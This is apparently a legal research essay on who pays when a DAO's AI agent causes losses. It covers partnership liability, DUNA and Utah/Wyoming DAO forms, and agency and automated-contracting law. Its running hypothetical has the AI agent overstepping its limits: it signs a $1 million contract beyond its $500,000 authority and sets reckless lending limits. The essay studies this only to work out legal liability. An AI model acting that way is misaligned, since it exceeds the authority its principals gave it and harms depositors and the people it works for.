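A partner who pays more than a fair share can recover the excess from the others, under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 16807*. Under section 16401(b), in Counsel Stack's *California § 16401*, each partner is entitled to an equal share of the profits and bears losses in the same proportion. So unless the partners have agreed otherwise, the fund and the small holder bear the same amount.

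The table shows four ways to divide the $4 million, depending on who the partners are and how they share it. If only the 200 voters are partners and they share it by tokens, the fund's share is 30%, the same as its share of the votes cast.

| Party | All 2,000 holders, by tokens | All 2,000 holders, equally | 200 voters, by tokens | 200 voters, equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund, 12% | $480,000 | $2,000 | $1,200,000 | $20,000 |
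| Small holder, 0.01% | $400 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Opponent, 2% | $80,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Absent holder, 3% | $120,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |

All these figures would rise by a quarter if the DAO also owed the full $1 million on the service contract.

Under equal shares, the small holder and the fund would each pay $2,000, although the small holder's tokens correspond to $600 of the treasury and the fund's to $720,000. But partners can agree to a different split, and under RUPA a partnership agreement can be implied. If they agreed to share profits in proportion to tokens, they would share losses the same way without a separate agreement.

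The best evidence that token holders agreed to share money in proportion to their tokens would be a past payout on that basis, or a rule providing for one. Token-weighted voting also helps, although it shows how holders share control and not necessarily how they share money. In the Lido case, Judge Chhabria was willing to infer that the founders had replaced the default rules on joining and leaving a partnership. It seems, if anything, easier to infer that 2,000 strangers meant to share in proportion to their tokens.

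Dividing a loss by tokens is also easier in practice than dividing it equally. A court can't divide it equally without knowing how many partners there are, and one person may control a hundred addresses while a single exchange account holds tokens for thousands of customers. Division by tokens requires only each partner's holding and the total supply, excluding any tokens that belong to the DAO itself. Lido's founders, for example, put 36% of its tokens into the treasury at the start. The realistic figures for the fund are therefore $480,000 or $1.2 million, depending on whether the absentees count as partners.

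People who earned their tokens by working for the DAO might try to avoid sharing the loss by citing *Kovacik v. Reed* (1957), a California case that excused a partner who had contributed work but no money. RUPA's drafters list the case as contrary to their rule, under which such a partner shares losses like the other partners.

### Opponents and absentees

The opponent's "no" vote has no effect on what the depositors can claim. It might matter among the partners, because under RUPA's default rules a majority decides ordinary business, but anything outside the ordinary course needs every partner's consent. The opponent could argue that handing the lending limits to an AI agent was far from ordinary. The likely answer is that people who join an organization run by token votes have agreed to be bound by them. Selling the tokens before the AI agent started work would have protected the opponent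 much better than voting against it.

The absent holder's liability depends almost entirely on who counts as a partner, which lawyers disagree about. The argument for including passive holders is that partnership depends on a *right* to share in control, whether or not anyone uses it. RUPA's drafters note that courts have read this right broadly, letting partners take part in management and receive information even when a decision does not need their consent. The absent holder could have voted at any time and stood to gain from any payout, while the depositors had no vote and no share in the profits, so it seems hard to justify leaving the loss with them.

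The opposing argument is that buying a token is only an investment. Kitco's *Column* (2023) reports that defense lawyers in the bZx case denied that token holders had agreed to share profits and losses as business partners do. Many people buy tokens on an exchange hoping to sell them for more, as they might buy shares. Harris Sliwoski thinks later rulings could narrow the group of liable holders, since courts seem to recognize that token-weighted voting makes it awkward to hold every holder liable for everything.

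The argument that holders never agreed is weak, since people can form a partnership without meaning to and courts can infer that they share losses. Lack of influence is a better defense, because a holder with 0.01% of the tokens will almost never decide a vote. This defense is much less help to a holder with 3% who didn't vote, since those tokens would have made up 7% of the votes cast.

The figures in this example strengthen Commissioner Mersinger's objection that liability for voting deters people from voting. By voting, the small holder gains a 0.01% say and takes on a $1,000 share of the loss, as well as the risk that the depositors demand the full $4 million from them. A holder who doesn't vote owes nothing. Each holder who abstains for this reason also increases the share owed by those who still vote. If turnout fell from 40% to 20% of the tokens and the fund still voted, the fund's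 share would double to $2.4 million. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* already counts it as a danger that a few active voters can decide for a passive majority, and this rule would encourage that.

If every token holder is liable as a partner, holders gain nothing by abstaining from votes, because they are liable either way. But this rule discourages people from buying tokens, as the post on Eric Goldman's blog predicts. If only holders who can participate meaningfully are liable, most of the risk falls on large, public investors. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) observes that limited liability may be especially valuable to whoever controls a DAO, because that position is so visible. Any liability rule will deter something, but deterring votes seems worst, because it punishes people for supervising the organization.

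### Depositors who hold tokens

A depositor who holds a few tokens can still sue. Under the 1914 partnership act, a firm was liable for a partner's wrongs only to people who were not partners, but RUPA's drafters removed that restriction. If all holders shared the $4 million liability in proportion to their tokens, a depositor who lost $100,000 and holds 0.1% of the tokens would recover $100,000 and pay $4,000. The greater danger is that other depositors could demand the entire $4 million from this depositor, who has revealed their name by suing.

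Holding tokens may also make a depositor's case harder to prove. Troutman's *Plaintiff, Partner, or Neither* (2022) notes that partners in California owe one another only a duty to avoid gross negligence, recklessness, intentional misconduct and knowing violations of law. The defendants could argue that a depositor who is also a partner must prove one of these, while an outsider need only prove ordinary negligence. Reckless lending limits might meet the higher standard.

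The bZx victims' lawyers seem to have seen this difficulty, since their proposed class covered users whose funds the attacker had stolen but left out anyone who had lost only BZRX, the governance token. Troutman took this to imply that the named plaintiffs had never held any BZRX. The lending DAO's depositors could go further and exclude everyone who held its tokens, but that would leave some victims out of the lawsuit.

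### If the DAO were a nonprofit association

In California, a member of a nonprofit association is not liable for the association's debts merely by being a member, according to Justia's *2007 California Corporations Code Chapter 1. Liability* (2007). Creditors must also pursue the association's assets before a member's, according to Epsten's *Corp. Code §18270. Levying by Judgment Creditor of Unincorporated Association*.

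Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 18610* makes a member liable for an association's contract only in certain cases. Members are liable if they accept personal responsibility in a signed writing, or if they expressly authorize or ratify the specific contract and there is written evidence that they did. They are also liable if they sign without authority or without revealing that they act for the association. Members who knowingly take a benefit under the contract are liable up to the value of that benefit.

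Members are liable for a tort if they expressly assumed liability, their own tortious conduct caused the harm, or another law makes them liable. The California Law Revision Commission (2005), which advises the state on its statutes, wanted courts to read "tortious conduct" broadly, to include directing or authorizing someone else to commit a tort.

If the lending DAO were a nonprofit, the absent holder and the opponent would probably owe nothing. Those who voted yes would have a good defense on the $1 million service contract, because they had given only general approval for deals of up to $500,000 and had never approved this one. A later vote to accept that contract by name could defeat this defense, and the blockchain's record of the vote might well count as a writing. The yes voters would be liable for the reckless limits only if voting for the AI agent was itself careless.

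The protection has exceptions. A member who controls an association and treats it as a personal business can be liable for its debts, as a controlling shareholder sometimes is. The Law Revision Commission also warns that members who own property in common may be liable for its negligent maintenance even if they did nothing wrong. Its example is a homeowners' association, and extending this liability to a DAO's treasury would be difficult.

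This protection doesn't help the lending DAO's holders, because their organization lends for profit, but a DAO that makes grants could rely on it. Wyoming law offers members a similar protection if their DAO organizes as a decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), which needs at least 100 members.

### Finding the holders and the money

So far, claimants have sued whoever they could find. The bZx victims named founders and investors, and Samuels turned to Lido's investors because its founders were out of reach. The lending DAO's venture fund would be the obvious first defendant, regardless of its proper share of the liability.

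If a holder with 12% of the tokens pays the whole $4 million, and all holders are partners who share losses in proportion to their tokens, it can claim $3.52 million from the others. The absent holder owes it $120,000 and the opponent owes it $80,000, amounts worth suing for. The other 1,997 holders owe an average of about $1,660 each, which is less than it would cost to identify and sue most of them.

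Under section 16807(c), if some partners fail to contribute, the rest must cover the gap in proportion to their own shares, so the partners who can be found pay more. If only the fund and the opponent could be traced, they would split the $4 million twelve to two. The fund would pay about $3.43 million and the opponent, who had voted against the AI agent, about $571,000.

Tracing the others is possible but slow. An exchange that checks its customers' identities can often link an address to a name if a court orders it to. An American court may not have power over holders abroad, and a judgment is of little use unless it can be enforced against assets somewhere. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) identifies the lack of a principal office and holders' use of pseudonyms as major obstacles to determining which jurisdiction's law governs a DAO that is a partnership. *Open Problems in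 DAOs* (2023) lists the enforcement of judgments against members and the insolvency of a DAO as questions for further research.

Insolvency could make collection easier. Under section 16807(f), a court-appointed representative of the creditors can enforce the partners' duty to contribute. One representative with access to exchange records could pursue hundreds of small shares more cheaply than the depositors could separately.

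The $6 million in the treasury is the easiest money to reach, but token holders could vote to pay it out first. Harris Sliwoski reports that in 2023 a group bought Nouns DAO tokens cheaply and used their votes to extract $27 million. The depositors should therefore ask early for an order freezing the treasury until judgment. They might also get one against the fund's assets, because RUPA's drafters note that a creditor can typically attach a partner's property by showing that the partnership's own assets are being hidden or are inadequate. The $4 million shortfall is good evidence that the partnership's assets are inadequate.

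A court order alone cannot stop a smart contract, so the depositors need an order against a person who can stop the payment. The five signers can switch off the AI agent, but they may not be able to block a transfer that the token holders have approved. Part of the treasury may be in a stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar, and some issuers can freeze their tokens at any address.

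The venture fund also has reason to want the money frozen. If the holders split the $6 million in proportion to their tokens, the fund would receive $720,000, but its share of the unpaid debt would rise by the same amount, from $480,000 to $1.2 million. It would break even only if every other holder paid their share of the debt. Anonymous holders could keep their payout and disappear, leaving the fund to face a claim for the full $10 million.

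## What a registered legal form protects and what it leaves exposed

The venture fund could owe the depositors millions because the lending DAO has no legal form of its own. If the token holders had adopted one before the AI agent started work, the depositors could generally have collected the $6 million treasury but nothing from people who had only held or voted tokens. American states offer DAOs two main legal forms, a nonprofit association and a variant of the limited liability company. Legislators wrote both with token votes and smart contracts in mind, so neither fits an AI agent well.

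### The nonprofit association

The DUNA began with the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024). The Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, had lobbied for it. Its *CCI Support Letter WY SF 50* (2024) argued that existing forms, including a DAO company Wyoming already offered, suited few DAOs because they presumed central management, made membership hard to transfer or threatened members' privacy. Two more states passed similar laws in 2026. The West Virginia Legislature's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* took effect on July 1, and the Alabama Legislature's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Law* (2026) on October 1.

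A DUNA needs at least 100 members who have agreed on a common nonprofit purpose and chosen to organize under the act. A court can infer the agreement from their conduct. Unless the DAO's own rules differ, anyone who buys a voting token becomes a member. Wyoming requires no filing to create a DUNA, so there is no certificate to show a court. A DUNA also need not keep a list of members. One with 130 token-holding addresses might therefore struggle to prove that they belonged to at least 100 different people, though the lending DAO, with 2,000 holders, could probably prove it.

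All three acts make the DUNA a separate legal entity in contract and tort. A person is not liable for the DUNA's breaches of contract or torts "merely because" that person is a member or administrator, or takes part in managing it. A judgment against the DUNA is not a judgment against its members. If the treasury can't cover the DUNA's debts, creditors can't pursue members on the basis of membership alone, as they could pursue partners.

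Wyoming amended its act, effective July 1, 2026. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) replaces "merely because" with "solely because" in the law on ordinary nonprofit associations but keeps "merely" in the DUNA provisions. The two words are so close in meaning that a court would be unlikely to treat members of the two kinds of association differently. A more useful change clarifies that an administrator need not be a member, so an outside company can serve as administrator. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* explains that a DUNA that falls below 100 members automatically becomes an ordinary nonprofit association, unless its rules provide otherwise.

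Alabama apparently intended the same, but its legislature made a drafting error. The conversion provision refers to the DUNA sections themselves, so a DUNA that has fallen below 100 members can convert only if it meets their requirements, including the 100-member minimum. Under a literal reading, an Alabama DUNA with 99 members can only dissolve. A court would probably correct the reference.

### Whether a lending business can be a nonprofit

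A DUNA may run a profitable business, but it must spend the profits on its nonprofit purpose or set them aside for it. It may not pay dividends, but it may pay reasonable compensation for services, including voting, and may buy back membership interests. When it winds up, it must pay its debts before the members divide what is left.

A lending DAO that uses its interest income to maintain the lending service could plausibly have a nonprofit purpose under Alabama's act, which lists administering a network of smart contracts as an example. But the act also defines a nonprofit purpose as one where no income or profit is distributable to members or administrators, so a lending DAO that pays its profits to token holders does not qualify.

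Buybacks are the difficult case because they do much of what dividends do. They pay the holders who sell and tend to raise the price for those who stay. DL News' *How Alabama and West Virginia gave DAOs a much needed win* mentions a Lido DAO vote on using 10,000 stETH, a token that represents staked ETH, to buy back LDO. The DUNA acts allow buybacks anyway. A depositor could still argue that regular buybacks out of profits are really dividends, and could say the same of "compensation" for voting that rises with the number of tokens voted.

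Wyoming's 2026 amendment may slightly strengthen that argument. The 2024 definition required a common nonprofit purpose "except as permitted" by the section on payments, and the amendment appears to delete that exception.

None of the three acts specifies whether members keep their liability protection when a DUNA pays a forbidden dividend. One reading is that the payment is unlawful but the DUNA and its members' protection survive. Another is that an organization that exists to enrich its holders never had a nonprofit purpose and so was never a DUNA. California's exclusion for associations formed under another statute would then not apply, and the payouts would be good evidence of a partnership. This second reading is probably the depositors' best argument for holding members liable. It is much more persuasive against a DAO that promised its holders a share of the profits from the start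 than against one that made a single improper payment.

### Who owes the administrator's duties

An administrator is a person the members authorize to carry out administrative or operational tasks at their direction. In the lending DAO, the AI agent does much of that work. But "person" in the acts means an individual, a company or another legal entity, so an AI agent cannot be an administrator or a member, however many tokens it controls.

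A DUNA may nevertheless adopt "any reasonable algorithmic means" to set its procedures for making organizational decisions, but only for decisions about the blockchain technology it uses. That probably includes lending limits stored in a smart contract but not a $1 million service contract with an outside company. The depositors could also dispute whether it was reasonable to use a language model that nobody had tested on lending decisions. Winning that point would not by itself remove the members' liability protection, because the acts do not make that protection depend on whether the algorithmic means were reasonable.

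If software does the administrator's work, quite possibly nobody owes the administrator's duties. A DUNA need not have an administrator, and if the members select none, the statutes do not treat any member as the administrator. Members do not owe the association a fiduciary duty just because they are members. Alabama and West Virginia require a member who acts on the association's behalf to act in its interest, but a member who only votes may not be acting on its behalf.

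The contributor company and the five signers are the most likely administrators. If the token holders' vote authorized the company to run the AI agent, the company fits the definition well. The signers fit it if the holders appointed them. But an administrator has only the duties that come with the authorization. A proposal that appoints five people to hold keys but doesn't specify when they must use them may not oblige anyone to watch the AI agent. The DAO's written rules can also excuse administrators from paying damages to the association or its members, including for ordinary carelessness, except in cases such as intentional harm, disloyalty and improper distributions.

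An administrator owes these duties to the association, so the depositors would have to sue under the general law of negligence whether or not the DUNA had one. The lack of an administrator can still cost them money. A DUNA can sue its own administrator, and the damages would go into the treasury, where creditors could reach them. When an ordinary company fails, its claims against careless directors are sometimes among its more valuable assets. A DUNA run by an AI agent, with no administrator, may have no such claim. The token holders could easily fix this by naming an administrator in the proposal and requiring that person to supervise the agent, but the acts do not oblige them to.

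The lack of an administrator also complicates serving court papers. A claimant must serve the DUNA's appointed agent for service or someone authorized to run its affairs, and may serve an ordinary member only if neither is available. Appointing an agent for service is optional in Wyoming and Alabama. West Virginia requires it, and a person authorized to administer the association must sign the filing. A West Virginia DUNA therefore has to put at least one name on record, even if an AI agent does all the work.

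### Companies managed by code

Wyoming had earlier gone much further in letting software run an organization. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) let a DAO organize as a limited liability company managed either by its members or by a smart contract. The act called the second kind "algorithmically managed" and allowed it only if people could update the underlying smart contracts.

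Wyoming allowed management by smart contract alone for less than a year before the legislature abolished it in *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022). Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109* (2026) shows that the current rule gives management to "its members or the members and any applicable smart contracts". The 2022 act also extended the upgrade requirement to every smart contract that a DAO company uses. It made a company subject to dissolution once no natural person controls it, and any interested party can ask a court to order the dissolution.

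The National Law Review's *With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race with Wyoming* (2023) points to one likely reason for the retreat. When people abuse a company, a court can "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the company and holding its members liable. If code is the only manager, the court might find no wrongdoer except the code, which can't pay anyone. Tennessee's 2022 law, by contrast, allows "smart-contract managed" organizations and, at least as the National Law Review described it in 2023, does not require a natural person in control.

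The upgrade requirement helps claimants because it means someone should be able to repair or stop a harmful program, and because it undercuts the argument that nobody controls the code, which worked for Tornado Cash's unalterable contracts. But Wyoming defines a smart contract as code that relies on a blockchain, and an AI agent typically runs on ordinary servers using a model that belongs to someone else. The requirement therefore covers the contract that stores the lending limits but not the AI agent that chooses them. The rule about a natural person fits AI agents better. The lending DAO would satisfy it today, because its holders chose the AI agent and three signers can switch it off. If the signers lost their keys and the holders stopped voting, it would be much less clear whether the DAO still satisfied the rule.

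The lending DAO could use this form without giving up its profits, since a Wyoming DAO company can have any lawful purpose. It would have to file articles of organization, identify the smart contracts that run it and keep a registered agent in the state.

### Utah and the vote against paying

Utah also allows a DAO to have any lawful purpose. Under the Utah Legislature's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act*, members risk only what they have committed to the DAO on the blockchain. The act makes an unusual exception when a DAO refuses to obey an enforceable judgment. Members who voted against paying "may be liable" for the money, each in proportion to their share of the governance rights. FindLaw's *Utah Code § 48-5-202. Limited liability* (2025) has the same wording as of January 2025.

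Suppose the lending DAO were a Utah organization and the depositors won a $10 million judgment. If the venture fund voted against paying and the DAO refused to pay, the fund could owe 12% of the judgment, or $1.2 million, while its share of the treasury is worth only $720,000. On this reading of the rule, any holder who votes against paying risks owing more than their share of the treasury, because the judgment is larger than the treasury.

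The rule does not apply when a DAO does nothing. If nobody proposes paying a judgment, or too few holders vote, then no member has voted against payment. The absent holder could keep an interest in the treasury worth $180,000 without risk. Utah lets members vote by proxy, so a holder whose AI delegate votes against paying a judgment might be liable for a vote they never knew about.

Utah and Wyoming also treat a missing administrator differently. In Utah, unless the by-laws require administrators, an administrator's powers and tasks pass to the members as a class. The members are then formally in charge of the AI agent, although 2,000 people sharing that task may supervise it no better than if no one were in charge. The members take on no fiduciary duties and keep their limited liability.

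Utah's act also covers a "failure event," meaning a coding error or an attack that disables the DAO or fundamentally changes how it should operate. Members keep their protection when one occurs, but whoever deployed or upgraded the DAO may be liable for bad faith or gross negligence. The contributor company would presumably argue that this standard protects it from claims of ordinary negligence. The depositors could reply that when an AI agent chooses bad limits, the fault is poor judgment by a program working as designed, not a coding error.

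Organizers forming a DAO in Utah originally had to show that its code was public and had passed a security review. The legislature has amended those requirements since 2024. Any such rule would be hard to apply to an AI agent built on a commercial model, because developers rarely publish their models, and a review of the surrounding code reveals little about how the agent will make decisions such as setting a lending limit.

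### Foreign companies and foundations

The Marshall Islands has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2022, whether or not they operate for profit. American courts generally apply the law of the place of registration when they decide whether a company's members owe its debts, so foreign registration can protect members in a California lawsuit too. The company itself can still be sued in the United States if it does business there.

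Membership in the registered entity matters more than its location. Many DAOs have set up a foundation to sign contracts and hold assets while the token holders keep voting outside it. DL News quotes Miles Jennings and Aiden Slavin of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm as saying that some foundations spread risk but others brought opacity and inefficiency. The more basic problem for token holders is that if they are not members of the foundation and still run a business together, a court can treat them as partners, just as it could if the foundation did not exist.

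### What no form covers

The words "merely because" protect people from liability for being members, but not from liability for their own conduct. The Utah Legislature expressly preserved a member's liability in tort for a "wrongful act or omission". The contributor company that configured the AI agent carelessly would be as exposed in a DUNA as in a partnership. So would a signer who saw the reckless limits and left the AI agent running, if the law gave that signer a duty to act. Members who personally guarantee a contract also remain bound by it.

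Holders cannot escape liability for a loss by adopting a legal form afterward. Under Wyoming's DUNA act, members of an organization that merges into a DUNA keep any personal liability they already had. If the lending DAO reorganized the day after the AI agent's losses, the venture fund would still face the depositors' claim as a partner.

Registering under state law also does not exempt a DAO from federal regulation. Bean and Kistner originally ran bZx through a limited liability company, and they still had to settle with the CFTC in their own names. The federal rules on liability for controlling a violator or knowingly helping one apply to any form of organization. A penalty against the DAO itself would come out of its treasury. If the regulator collected first, a penalty as large as Ooki DAO's would cut the lending DAO's treasury from $6 million to about $5.4 million.

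Congress has considered reducing regulatory exposure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Crypto Market Structure Bill* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee approved its version of the Digital Asset Market Clarity (CLARITY) Act on May 14, 2026. A later Senate text added protection for decentralized governance systems. It would direct the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to focus on activities relevant to actual control, according to the firm's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). That would shift attention in the lending DAO towards the venture fund or the signers and away from the small holder.

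The bill then failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026). A day later, PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) described an industry turning to the SEC and the CFTC for answers. Even if the bill had passed, its governance provision would have mattered little to the depositors, because it concerns how the SEC applies its rules, not who pays a DAO's debts.

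Courts can also pierce the veil. The DUNA acts do not rule this out, because general principles of law and equity apply wherever the acts do not displace them. Judges usually require more than an unpaid debt. They look for owners who treated the entity's money as their own, and for an unjust result if those owners kept their protection. A small holder faces almost no risk of this, but the venture fund would face more if it had used its votes to lend treasury money to its own companies.

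Holders who drain the treasury after the loss may have to return the money. Creditors can generally recover what an insolvent debtor gives away, so the depositors could pursue whoever received a payout without having to get a court to disregard the DUNA's separate legal status.

### The lending DAO with a shield

The table compares what each token holder might owe just for holding tokens, leaving aside any fault of their own. The first column assumes that all 2,000 holders are partners and share the $4 million shortfall in proportion to their tokens. The last column assumes that the lending DAO is a Utah organization that refuses to pay a $10 million judgment.

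| Party | No registered form | Valid DUNA | Utah DAO, if the holder votes against paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund, 12% | $480,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Small holder, 0.01% | $400 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Opponent, 2% | $80,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Absent holder, 3% | $120,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

The first column understates the difference for the fund, because the depositors could demand the whole $4 million from it. In a valid DUNA, they could demand nothing from the fund and the treasury would cover 60% of their losses, so someone who lost $100,000 would receive $60,000. If the other party to the service contract also had a valid claim for $1 million and all creditors shared equally, the treasury would cover only about 55% of each claim, leaving the depositors roughly $4.5 million short.

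The depositors could recover the rest only by proving that the contributor company, the signers or the developer was at fault, or that the lending DAO never qualified as a DUNA. The second argument is a serious one because a DUNA must be a nonprofit and this DAO makes profits. A Wyoming company or a Utah DAO would protect the holders more reliably, because neither has to be a nonprofit.

### Whether token holders should have this protection

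The best argument for the shield is that it removes the penalty on voting that Commissioner Mersinger criticized. In a DUNA, a small tokenholder can vote to replace a reckless AI agent without risking more than their tokens. The shield also makes it easier to recruit signers, although it doesn't protect them from liability for their own mistakes.

Registration also helps claimants, because a DUNA can own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. The depositors would not have to spend months arguing over whether the lending DAO exists, or serve it through a chat box as the CFTC served Ooki DAO. This benefit is weaker than supporters suggest, since Judge Orrick had already found that an unregistered DAO can be sued. It is strongest in West Virginia, where a DUNA must name someone to accept legal papers.

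The argument against limited liability is that it moves losses to people who had no vote. It can also make a bad gamble attractive to the voting holders. Suppose an AI agent has a 60% chance of earning the lending DAO $5 million and a 40% chance of losing $10 million. On average, the gamble loses $1 million. But the holders cannot lose more than the $6 million treasury, so on average they gain $600,000 while the depositors lose $1.6 million. Holders with limited liability might therefore approve an AI agent that partners who could pay their debts would reject.

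A DUNA weakens this incentive by forbidding dividends, though buybacks can restore some of it. The incentive is undiminished in a Wyoming company or a Utah DAO. Shareholders of ordinary companies have the same incentive, but a bank that takes deposits must hold capital against losses. The DUNA acts set no minimum capital requirement, and Utah's act expressly rules out such a requirement. These acts don't require insurance either.

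Supporters can reply that depositors chose to deal with the DAO and could have checked the treasury's balance on the blockchain first. That reply is fair about the treasury but weaker about the AI agent. A depositor can see that the treasury holds $6 million against $10 million of deposits, but has no practical way to test how the agent will set next month's limits. The contributor company could have tested the agent, and the shield does not block a negligence claim against the company.

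## When the AI agent's act counts as the organization's act

The figures so far hold only if the lending DAO owes what its AI agent lost and promised to pay. The DAO could dispute both debts by arguing that its token holders never approved a $1 million contract and that nobody in the organization chose the reckless lending limits. Agency law usually settles arguments like these, but judges developed it for people and companies, and it is hard to apply to software.

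### How a legal agent binds a principal

A legal agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Both must agree to the arrangement. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the sections printed in the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a legal agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on the principal's words and conduct. If the lending DAO hired a human dealmaker with a $500,000 limit, the dealmaker would have actual authority to rent servers for $400,000 but not for $1 million.

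The DAO might still have to honor the larger contract. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief traces to something the principal said or did. If the DAO had introduced the dealmaker to suppliers as its head of purchasing and kept quiet about the limit, a supplier could probably enforce the $1 million contract. The dealmaker's own assurances would not be enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same rule in Australian law, called ostensible authority.

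A hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that give a legal agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected if they had known about the principal. This could matter on a blockchain, where a supplier may see only an account number and not know that a DAO is behind it.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act, which means approving it afterwards. The act then has the same effect as if the legal agent had been authorized all along.

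An employer is vicariously liable only for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment. For this purpose, a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal may dictate how they do the job, even if it never actually does so. The rule generally does not cover independent contractors. The scope of employment includes assigned work, even when the employee does it badly, but not an independent course of conduct in which the employee has no intention of serving the employer. An employer is therefore liable if a delivery driver speeds on the way to a customer, but usually not if the driver uses the van to rob a bank.

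### Tool or substitute employee

All of these rules require a person between the AI agent and the organization. Under comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. The comment describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). Kleinberger (2011) gives the same rule in a textbook on agency law and applies it even to a program that serves as an intermediary.

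Lawyers can conclude from this that whatever a tool does, its user has done. This is the instrument view. If a shop's software sends a customer an invoice, the shop has sent it. The shop cannot argue that the software exceeded its authority, because authority is something one person gives another.

The analogy view borrows the rules of agency law even though software is not a person. Chopra and White proposed in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law treat sufficiently capable programs as legal agents of their users. A user would answer for what a program did within its authority, and outsiders would bear some of the risk when it exceeded that authority. Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) focuses on torts and compares the person behind an AI system to an employer. Ayres and Balkin (2024) call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and would judge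 them by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, so nobody has to prove a program's intent.

Kolt is more cautious in *Governing AI Agents*. He uses agency law to identify problems such as hidden information and excessive discretion, but doubts that its usual remedies will work on software, because an AI agent has no reason to obey comparable to a person's risk of losing a bonus or a job.

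Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent. They fear that such language could lead to legal personhood for software, and then to liability shields for the businesses behind it. They would use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. For example, a shop's ordering interface can reject an order above a set price, which is more reliable than telling an employee not to place one.

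The best argument for the instrument view is that the user chose to rely on software and can test it, restrict it or do without it. The view also avoids losses for which neither the user nor the software is responsible, because it treats the software's acts as the user's. The best argument against it is that it assumes the software follows instructions, as a tool does. Powell points out that the Restatement's 2006 comment describes programs "at present" and seems to refer to rule-following software. An AI agent that negotiates a contract by email is more like a junior employee than an invoicing program, and outsiders deal with it much as they would with an employee.

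Under both views, the user is responsible for what the AI agent does within its instructions. The views differ when the agent exceeds those instructions, because under the analogy view the user can avoid responsibility by relying on a limit that the outsider knew about or failed to check.

### Contracts that no person has read

Before AI agents existed, American statutes had already settled that software can form contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as it appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, provides that the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. Despite the name,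 an electronic agent is not a legal agent. UETA's drafters called it a tool in their comments and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results.

The lending DAO therefore can't escape the service contract by showing that no human read it. Under the third paragraph of section 14, which the Maine Legislature also enacted, ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms. But the section has no rule for an electronic agent that promises more than its user wanted. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

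The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for national legislatures, addressed the gap in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). The Model Law's basic rule follows the instrument view and attributes an action by an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. However, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew that, or could reasonably be expected to have known it.

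This is a sensible compromise because it keeps the user responsible for most errors but prevents a supplier from profiting from an obvious one. It is a model, not binding law in California, so the lending DAO would have to rely on the law of mistake there. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), the California Supreme Court let a car dealer out of a sale after a newspaper misprinted a price about $12,000 too low. The buyer had not known of the error, but the court found that enforcing the bargain would be unconscionable. An oversized contract at a fair market price would be much harder to escape on that ground.

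### What courts and tribunals have decided

The leading case on disputed contracts made by programs is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's highest court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded by algorithm. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the program lacked market data. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine removed other offers from the market. The exchange's software then closed out two customers' positions by buying ether from B2C2 at the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

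Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, which required B2C2 to have known of the customers' error. A majority of the court held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time of writing the program until the trades. The programmer had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for reversing them. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

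The majority relied on the algorithm being deterministic and doing only what its programmer had told it to do. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody at the contributor company decided in advance what the AI agent should do with a $1 million offer, so a court might find that the programmer had no relevant intention. Blycha and colleagues argue that attributing a programmer's intention to software becomes more strained the further the software departs from what its operator had in mind. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply to the lending DAO.

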